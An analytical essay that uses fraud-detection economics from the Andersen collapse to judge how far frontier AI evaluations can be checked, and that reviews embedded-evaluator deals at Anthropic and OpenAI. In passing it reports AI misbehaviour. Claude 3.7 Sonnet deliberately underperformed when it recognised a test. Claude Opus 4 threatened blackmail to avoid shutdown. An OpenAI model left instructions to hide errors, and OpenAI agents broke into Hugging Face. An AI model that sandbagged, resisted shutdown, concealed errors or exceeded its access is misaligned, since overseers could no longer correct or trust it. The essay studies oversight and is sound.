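If users cannot tell good audits from bad ones, some false accounts should go undetected for years. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate how many do.

After Enron, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who did not want to inherit somebody else's scandal. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for the next Enron among them. Dyck and colleagues made two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies before the scandal, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud already under way among them. If both hold, then

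chance of detection in normal times = share of other companies exposed ÷ share of former Andersen clients exposed.

They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The ratio was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors helped reveal, 0.34 for restatements other than clerical corrections, 0.47 for shareholder suits alleging securities fraud, and 0.52 for SEC accounting cases. Their preferred estimate is 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which combines the first two categories because the new auditors were best placed to catch them. It implies that about two in three frauds normally go undetected.

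The same method gives an estimate of how common fraud is. From 1998 to 2005, an average of 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by 0.33 gives about 10 per cent, with an interval from 7 to 14 per cent.

The assumption about Andersen's clients has good support. None of eight measures showed significantly more misconduct among them in 1998 to 2000, which agrees with Eisenberg and Macey's count of restatements. Andersen audited unusually many utilities and few banks, but the results barely changed when Dyck and colleagues left those industries out. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant differences. This check is a little less reassuring for shareholder suits, where the ratio was still 0.63, with only 53 cases.

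The assumption that scrutiny exposed everything is surely false. If some former Andersen clients still escaped detection, the normal detection rate was even lower than one in three, so Dyck and colleagues call their figure for fraud a lower bound.

The estimate could still be too high for other reasons. A nervous new auditor might insist on restating a figure that most accountants would have accepted, which would make ordinary scrutiny look more lax than it was. Auditors detected only 21 of the frauds in the sample. The 10 per cent figure also comes from applying a detection rate for accounting misconduct to all securities suits, and using the suits' own rate of 0.47 would give about 7 per cent. The suits ended in settlements, so no court established that anyone had meant to deceive. Still, when Dyck and colleagues combined all four measures, they put the undetected share between 51 and 70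 per cent, which would have to be far too high for the problem to be small.

Not all of this is the auditors' fault. Sotheby's shareholders sued because the auction house had not told them that its revenue depended on price fixing, which an audit of the accounts is not designed to find.

The estimate also helps with *p*, the chance of exposure, which nobody had measured in the earlier models. Suppose one fraud in three comes to light, and the auditor loses a quarter of its clients each time, as ChuoAoyama did when it was suspended. An auditor would then lose by going along with any client that brought in less than about 8 per cent of the auditor's profit, and no large firm has many clients that bring in more. But an auditor who goes along with a fraud is exposed only if someone also shows that the auditor knew, so *p* is the chance that the fraud comes to light multiplied by the chance that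 someone then shows this. The case reports suggest that the second chance is small.

Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *The State of Audit Quality*, concluding that public company audits are better than people generally think. They judge audits by whether the accounts were accurate, and take a 5 per cent risk of error as a common rule of thumb. The two studies may be compatible, since both find that a large majority of companies report honestly. But any accuracy rate based on errors discovered later would need adjusting for undiscovered ones. If known errors affected 2 per cent of accounts and only a third of errors came to light, the true rate would be 6 per cent. Detection may have improved since 2003, however, because of the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms.

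### Six conditions for a check

Andersen's former clients were easier to catch because people with different interests re-examined the same transactions. Six conditions determine whether an outsider can check another assurance claim in this way.

An assurance claim can be checked only if both the claim and the standard it is judged against are precise. Measurements can disprove a claim that a chimney's emissions are below the legal limit, but almost no evidence could disprove a claim that the plant is responsibly managed. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) applies to AI tests two questions that scientists ask when they discuss a paper: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support?

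The assessor also needs evidence that the client does not control, such as a letter from the bank to the auditor rather than a screenshot from the client.

For an assurance claim to be checkable, other people must be able to repeat the measurement and get roughly the same answer without adopting the first assessor's judgement. Preferably, they should not rely on the same documents either, or they will repeat any mistakes in them.

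The outcome has to become known while it still matters. If a bond defaults eight years after an agency rated it, the investors have lost their money and the person who rated it may have retired. Sometimes a repeat measurement can take the place of an outcome. In Gujarat, repeat measurements showed that the pollution readings were wrong, so nobody had to wait for people to fall ill to find out.

Even when a claim fails spectacularly, the assessor may face no consequences unless someone can trace the failure to the assessor and rule out bad luck, a deceitful client or a later change.

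Finally, unfavourable results have to reach users. If clients can suppress them, the public record will be too flattering even when assessors are honest, as with New York's hiring software.

| Condition | Pollution reading | Company's cash balance | Bond rating | Finding that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise claim and standard | Yes, an amount against a legal limit | Yes, a sum at a named bank on a given date | Partly, since a grade expresses a degree of risk | Only if the report names the model version, tasks, tools and effort |
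| Evidence outside the client's control | Mostly, but a plant can prepare for an announced visit | Yes, if the bank replies directly to the auditor | Partly, since issuers supply private information | Rarely, since the developer supplies the model and the access |
| Repeatable measurement | Yes, usually within weeks | Yes, another auditor can ask the same bank | Another agency can rate the bond, but with its own judgement | Only with the same version, settings and access |
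| Outcome known in time | Yes, from a second sample | Yes, once somebody asks | Often years later | Perhaps only after someone does harm with the model |
| Failure traceable to the assessor | Yes, if the back-check is prompt | Usually, since the file shows whether the auditor asked | Hardly for one bond, better over many | Hard, because the model or the tools may have changed |
| Unfavourable results published | The regulator sees them, if the plant submits a report | A listed company must file audited accounts | An issuer may drop an agency it dislikes | Depends on the contract with the developer |

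A cash balance meets almost every condition for being checked, but somebody still has to check it, and Wirecard's went unconfirmed for three years. One default proves nothing about a rating agency, but Griffin and Tang could find a pattern of generous bond ratings across hundreds of securities. An assessor of frontier AI models (the most capable ones) may produce only a handful of reports a year, on models that differ from one another, so similar patterns would take a long time to appear.

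### What a record of passes can show

A user can learn little from an assessor's pass rate. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false, and an assessor passes every true claim and catches 60 per cent of the false ones. The assessor rejects 12 claims and passes 88, of which 8, or about 9 per cent, are false. If the assessor passed everything, 20 per cent of the passed claims would be false.

The careful assessor's passes are less than half as risky, but users see, at best, that one assessor passes 88 per cent of claims and the other passes 100 per cent. A few reports are not enough to tell them apart, because the careful assessor would pass five claims in a row 53 per cent of the time and ten in a row 28 per cent of the time. The chance of a careful assessor producing an unbroken run of passes falls below 5 per cent only when the run reaches 24.

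Real users are usually worse off than this. If clients withhold failed reports, both assessors have a published pass rate of 100 per cent. Clients may also sort themselves among assessors, as broker-dealers do among auditors. A strict assessor whose clients make false claims only 5 per cent of the time would pass 97 per cent of their claims, and could look more lenient than a mediocre assessor with worse clients.

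Giving an assessor some claims already known to be false is a much quicker test. The careful assessor would miss four of these in a row less than 3 per cent of the time, while the other would miss them every time. Undercover inspectors can test a garage this way by bringing in a car that ought to fail. Nobody can easily invent a listed company with false accounts to test an auditor. AI evaluators could be easier to test than auditors in this way, because a developer or regulator could give them one model known to have a capability along with others known to lack it.

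### Why a failed attempt does not prove inability

Before releasing a model, AI developers and outside evaluators test whether it could help someone do serious harm, for instance by hacking or making a biological weapon. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that a high score may lead the developer to add protections, such as making the public version refuse certain requests. A developer that believes a low score may decide it doesn't need them.

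One success shows that a model can do something, and other people can often verify it. For example, Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, points to new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which came with proofs that could be checked independently. Taylor, who runs an AI company, argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling further behind what they can do. This matters for dangerous capabilities because developers would most like an assurance that the capability is absent, which no single result can provide.

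Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who tries a hundred times will see no success about 90 per cent of the time. More generally, if *n* independent attempts all fail, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the success rate is below roughly

3/*n*,

or 3 per cent after a hundred attempts. Even that limit applies only to the tasks, instructions and tools in the test. It does not cover somebody who gives the model better tools next month.

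The quality of a test therefore depends heavily on elicitation, evaluators' efforts to bring out the most a model can do. The arithmetic is the same as for the careful assessor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that the test would detect it 60 per cent of the time if it were present. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the capability is 9 per cent. That chance would be 15 per cent if weak elicitation cut the detection rate to 30 per cent, and about 2 per cent if excellent elicitation raised it to 90 per cent. Nobody knows how often real tests miss a dangerous capability, and readers cannot estimate it if evaluators report only that they found nothing.

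Good elicitation takes time and money. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools) on a benchmark called ExploitBench cost tens of thousands of dollars in usage credits, not counting the engineers' work. A client can therefore weaken a test by setting a short deadline or a low budget, without asking anyone to lie. Gujarat's plants similarly weakened their audits by paying less than the cost of a proper one.

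Limited access also restricts what a test can show. When a model refuses a request, an evaluator who can use only the public version may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the developer has trained it to decline. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Such information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

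Agents make the results harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues argue that evaluators have to examine everything an agent did, because the agent may have reached the right answer through a shortcut, and a change in its score could come from any of several components. Agents produce far too many records for people to read, so evaluators use AI tools to search them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators used agents to search the records for harmful actions and acknowledged that this method had its own limitations and biases. An investigator who uses a flawed search tool to confirm that nothing else happened has the same problem as an evaluator with weak elicitation.

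Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, likewise found many existing evaluation practices ill-suited to systems that act on their own over time. Laboratory scores can also overstate or understate what people will achieve with a model. Chen and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, in which software developers took longer to finish their tasks with AI tools, although people had expected the tools to help.

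Imperfect tests are still useful. In the example above, a pass on a test that misses two in five capable models still lowers the estimated risk from 20 to 9 per cent. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, argues that imperfect evaluations are far better for policymakers than no evidence. But Manheim also wants reports to state who the evaluators were, what they did, their methods and their results, and complains that many AI companies release too little for anyone to interpret their results. In the example, too, a reader needs some idea of how good the test was before deciding how much to lower the estimate of risk.

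### Models that recognise a test

A factory can clean up for an inspector's visit because it knows the date. An AI model can similarly change its behaviour if the text of a test looks different from ordinary use. In March 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on tests of Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* describes one in which the model found information suggesting that a high score in biology would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. In one version of this test, the model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 33 per cent of runs. Under similar conditions, models that answered without first writing out their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in at most 1 per cent of runs.

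In one run, the model reasoned that a high score would prevent its release, and it gave several wrong answers. It then reasoned that the exercise was a test of ethics and that it should give the right ones. Recognizing a test could therefore lower or raise a score, depending on what the test seemed to be about. Either way, the evaluator learns how the model responds to an apparent test, but users want to know how it behaves the rest of the time.

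Capability tests become weaker if models sometimes underperform when they recognise that they are being tested. The earlier test would reveal a capability 60 per cent of the time. If a third of the capable models it would have caught score low for this reason, it catches only 40 per cent of capable models, and the chance that a model has the capability after a clean result rises from 9 to 13 per cent.

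The Apollo experiment does not show that real tests suffer this much. It tested a model that Anthropic has long since replaced, in a setting designed to give it a reason to do badly. A model may mention a test and behave no differently, or respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. But later research by Apollo and OpenAI also found that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has reported that during training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors from users.

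An AI model produces much of the evidence about itself, so an honest developer could pass misleading evidence to an honest evaluator without either of them realizing it. Financial auditors don't face this difficulty, because a company's bank balance has no influence on the letter that confirms it.

Controlled experiments can help. For example, an evaluator can give a model the same task with and without the features that make it look like a test. Many early studies lacked such a comparison. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, on tests of whether models covertly pursue aims their developers don't want. The institute complained that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, had no hypotheses or control conditions, and led people to exaggerated conclusions.

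In one much-publicised experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional man who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. The researchers had been trying to produce blackmail and had repeatedly closed off the model's other options. They argue that such demonstrations reveal real dangers, and one example is enough to show that a model can behave this way. But the experiment cannot show how often a model would do so in ordinary use, so an assessor who reported the result as a rate would also be making a false claim.

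### How quickly a finding goes out of date

A balance sheet describes a company's finances on a single date, so the facts it reports do not change while auditors check them. An AI developer may keep training a model after evaluators finish, or change its instructions, tools and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, but New York's hiring law lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year.

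They propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, would get in-depth reviews periodically and after a new release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change constantly. Users would then at least know whether the model now on sale is the one in the report.

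Changes to a model also make careless or acquiescent evaluators harder to catch. Suppose a second team finds a dangerous capability two months after the first team reported none. The first team may have done poor work, but the developer may also have improved the model, or someone may have built better tools for it. To tell these explanations apart, the second team needs the original version of the model, the same tools, and the first team's instructions and records. Without these, a back-check cannot show whether the first report was wrong when the evaluators signed it.

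A secure testing system might make repeat tests more acceptable to developers, who do not want to hand their models to outsiders. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests of proprietary models. Such a system could make it easier to believe that a test ran as described, but a weak set of questions would be just as likely to miss a dangerous capability.

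### Levels of assurance and narrower claims

Evaluations differ so much in depth that a reader needs to know how much each one took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally.

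Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require more access to private information and less reliance on company statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out deception by the company on any important matter, but Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

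The scale is useful because it grades reports largely by who controls the evidence, which a statement that an outside party tested the model leaves out. Its top level is very ambitious, given that financial auditors have long resisted promising to detect fraud, even with double-entry books, bank confirmations and a century of practice. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo, and could expect more work if developers adopted the proposal. The recommendations therefore deserve close examination, though the paper places current practice at only the lowest of its four levels.

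More access does not in itself make a claim true or testable. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. EY had years of access at Wirecard but did not have a letter from the Singapore bank, and that letter would have been different if the money wasn't there. An evaluator could likewise spend months inside an AI company without observing anything that tests its claims. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to get useful results from the access that leading AI companies have promised to outside evaluators.

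Apollo's plan for a pilot at OpenAI comes closer to this by starting with specific claims. Six of its staff are to work inside the company for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes Apollo's announcement. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
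- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
- If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo can examine the claim about incentives by looking at the training data and the rewards that OpenAI gave its models. The claim about internal use concerns past events, so checking it depends on how complete OpenAI's logs are. Both claims are easier to check than a general statement that the models are safe. Apollo plans to publish two reports on its methods and conclusions, including any questions it could not assess.

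The claim about detectability matters most, because the claims about tests and internal use both rest partly on finding nothing. A log with no flagged attempts at subversion is fairly reassuring if OpenAI's monitors would catch 90 per cent of them, but means very little if they would catch 10 per cent. Apollo could estimate that rate by adding known examples to the records and counting how many the monitors flag, though this would measure detection only for the kinds of example someone had thought to include.

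Because the claims are precise, a good result would also cover less. UA.News reports that Apollo's access is limited to the agreed claims, particular models and particular periods, so a favourable report would not apply to a model OpenAI trained afterwards. There are also limits on what evaluators can publish, which AI companies and evaluators were still negotiating in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. At OpenAI, Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but the company can ask it to redact confidential evidence behind them. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. A reader would then know that some evidence was missing, but would have to trust Apollo about what it showed.

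## Who pays, chooses and edits the evaluators of frontier AI

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is one of several arrangements that AI companies made with outside evaluators in late 2026. Before then, evaluators often tested a model shortly before its release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published survey answers in which OpenAI named METR, Apollo and the firm Pattern Labs among its outside testers. OpenAI said it had given testers early versions of its model o3 as well as release candidates.

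Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted companies to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with the same access as its employees. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Under both pledges the company still chooses who evaluates it.

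### Anthropic's paid and unpaid evaluators

Anthropic announced its first partner on 18 September. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. It said the work was too urgent to wait for a better arrangement, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

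Accenture had also been Anthropic's commercial partner since December 2025. On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They wanted evaluators that were not owned or governed by a frontier AI company, had no other significant business with one, and accepted no reward that depended on their findings. Faculty seems to fail the second test because its parent, Accenture, does business with Anthropic, a conflict similar to Andersen's at Enron.

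Accenture has thousands of other clients, so under DeAngelo's model it has more to lose from a scandal than a small research group, and more reason to test strictly. But that incentive is weak if few clients would leave, and most of them may not care how strictly Accenture tested an AI model, since they buy consulting and technology services.

METR uses its own money in its arrangement with Anthropic. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. A Reuters report carried by NDTV describes this access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, although it excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly as long as it doesn't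 reveal the redacted material.

METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows why the access matters. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed the claims in a risk report by Anthropic. That report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal monitoring for signs of faster research and a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. A reviewer in this position can find gaps in the company's argument, but an embedded evaluator has a better chance of finding an incident that the company never mentioned.

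Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The third tier, which METR has, combines employee-like access with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic can refuse publication of reviews in this tier, so a favourable one deserves more caution than a favourable review from METR.

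The publication terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks later said that Anthropic had become more open. The disagreement is partly genuine, since training details may be both valuable to a rival and necessary for judging a model's risk. But a company could also use a real trade secret as an excuse to hide an embarrassing fact, and readers of the redacted report would struggle to tell whether it had.

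### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It also includes protocols for publication, cooling-off periods, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave the fullest account of its terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and other misbehaviour in its models. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report publicly which requests OpenAI granted or refused.

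METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desired results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and can examine versions of the model saved during training, records of what the model did, and records from OpenAI's monitoring. The two organisations had also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the monitoring itself, but had not agreed on its scope.

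Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some. The blogger thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, a company that its client has tried to buy may have more to gain from that client than an auditor who can expect only next year's fee.

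The table compares the main arrangements.

| Evaluator and developer | Who pays | Who selects | Scope | Access | Duration | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Close to that of internal risk teams, with some exclusions | Unclear | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Limited | One review so far | Anthropic must approve |
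| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Model tests, including attempts to provoke misbehaviour | More limited than METR's | Investment planned over five years | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Agreed models, periods and staff | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no company funding | OpenAI | One large training run; a second study not settled | Saved versions and records from that run | Unclear | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
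| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI, which also approves staff | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Six weeks | Transluce controls the text; redactions; nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | "Deep access", not defined | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

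Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it agreed not to publish any results about such models. Embedded evaluation is supposed to reveal what happens before a release, so this restriction keeps some of the most useful results from the public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full report. This is a real safeguard if the committee acts on what it reads.

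OpenAI also controls which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest people. If someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI must also confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently, which could protect readers from gossip and misunderstandings. But an employee who wants to report something damaging must first become known to OpenAI, and many would presumably decide not to report it.

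Some of Apollo's terms make it harder for OpenAI to hide a bad result. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. By contrast, no auditor told Enron's shareholders which questions had gone unanswered.

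### Whether the pilots meet Altman's pledge

OpenAI has not yet provided the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it has no obvious reason to understate what it negotiated. METR wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She adds that talking to staff helps evaluators discover what they have overlooked. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

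OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. These are reasonable arguments for starting with a pilot, but they do not make the access employee-like. Anthropic gave METR access much closer to an employee's about a month after Amodei's pledge, so the obstacles could be overcome.

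Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the evaluators examine. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Almost no financial audit would meet the article's standard either, so it is more useful to ask whether the limits prevent the evaluators from answering what they set out to answer. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale said the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

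Apollo's position is awkward because in September it argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and in November it accepted less. It may have compromised to get any inside access, which seems sensible if the alternative was to keep testing only finished models. Apollo called its announcement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations and disclosed many of the limits, so readers can consider them when judging the result. But OpenAI's customers may hear only that outside experts worked there for four months.

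OpenAI also links the pilots to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI says the signatories "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Such an assessment could be quite narrow, so the pilots may well satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's pledge.

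### The three dismissed researchers

Before it announced the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the attack.

The reported reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, but the researchers see the wider episode differently. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access in his last week. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised continuing, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

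These accounts don't directly contradict each other, since the researchers could have broken a legitimate confidentiality rule and still be right that OpenAI was retreating from its pledge. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three shared, what they had permission to share, and how OpenAI treated similar breaches that had nothing to do with evaluators. The researchers have a grievance against their former employer, and OpenAI has an interest in defending its decision.

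The effect on future evaluations is the same whoever was right. An OpenAI employee who talks to Apollo or METR now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in connection with an outside collaboration. If the line between helping an evaluator and leaking a secret is unclear, a cautious employee will say less. Evaluators then depend more on documents and approved interviews, and may never learn what employees left out.

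Time was also short in the Hugging Face investigation. Mother Jones reports that the investigators at first had two days on site and eventually six, and that they had so many records to review that they relied heavily on AI agents.

### METR's donors and former colleagues

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so it does not depend on developers' fees, the most obvious source of pressure on auditors. According to its list of updates, it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

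Critics say the pressure has only moved elsewhere. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends this criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that released the letter on meaningful independence. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has given heavily to AI safety. People also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser at Transluce.

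Sacks and METR could both be right, because someone can own part of an AI company without being an executive there. In its own conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, METR suggests asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine oil companies whose investors fund a charity that funds the environmental inspectors.

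The comparison is fair as far as public trust is concerned, but it doesn't show which way any bias would run. A donor with a large stake in Anthropic might prefer a favourable report on Anthropic's models. The same donor may fund METR out of fear that AI is dangerous, and so might welcome an alarming report. METR could also be fair about the risks in general but kinder to one company than to its rivals. The links Bak-Coleman has mapped are consistent with all three possibilities and do not show that any donor has influenced a finding.

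The letter's standards also suit the organisations behind it. They count against Accenture because it has other business with Anthropic, but they cover donors who invest in the developers less fully. The public may also be unable to check such ties. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy that applies to funding and relationships with AI companies as well as to the companies' secrets, and sorts information into six levels, from public to closely restricted.

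A better test would compare judgements on the same evidence. Economists exposed underwriters' bias by comparing their recommendations with those of other banks. Someone could give METR and an evaluator with different donors the same records from Anthropic and OpenAI, with the companies' names removed, and see whether METR's assessments changed once it learned which company was which. Without something like this, the case against METR shows that it has a conflict of interest but doesn't show that its reports are biased.

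### Access as payment

An evaluator that takes no fees still needs developers' permission to study unreleased models. If it lost that permission, it would probably also find it harder to recruit researchers or raise money. Access therefore gives a developer the same kind of leverage as a fee, because the developer can withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

This matters more because there are so few developers. METR's list of updates includes ten reviews or tests of developers' models, risk reports, methods or monitoring between October 2025 and November 2026. Seven concerned Anthropic and three OpenAI. In DeAngelo's model, an evaluator with two equally valuable developers as clients gains by going along with a false claim unless the chance of exposure is above 50 per cent, even if it would lose both when exposed. With five developers the threshold is 20 per cent, and for an audit firm that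 would lose all of its 2,000 clients it is 0.05 per cent.

Donors give evaluators another reason to be strict, because the risk of losing donations after a scandal deters them in the same way as the risk of paying damages. As an invented example, suppose that an evaluator works with two developers and that access to each is worth $5 million. Suppose also that exposure for a lax evaluation would lose it a quarter of that business and $35 million in donations, about half of what METR recently raised. It should then refuse to be lax for one developer once the chance of exposure passes about 13 per cent. Donations have this effect only if donors want strict evaluations and would find out about a lax one. The calculation also ignores conscience, which may be important in organisations whose staff joined because they worry about AI.

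The developers depend on the evaluators too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. A developer that dismissed METR after a critical report would struggle to replace it and would attract attention. OpenAI reduces this dependence by working with four evaluators at once, on different terms. It could let its agreement with a troublesome evaluator lapse and still say truthfully that outsiders assess its models.

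Several current arrangements may lead to better access later. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the present review. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a longer assessment and broader access in early 2027, but have not finalised the details. UA.News reports that Apollo regards its pilot as a first step towards broader rights. An evaluator who donates six weeks of work in the hope of a better second engagement is making an investment much like an auditor's low-balling.

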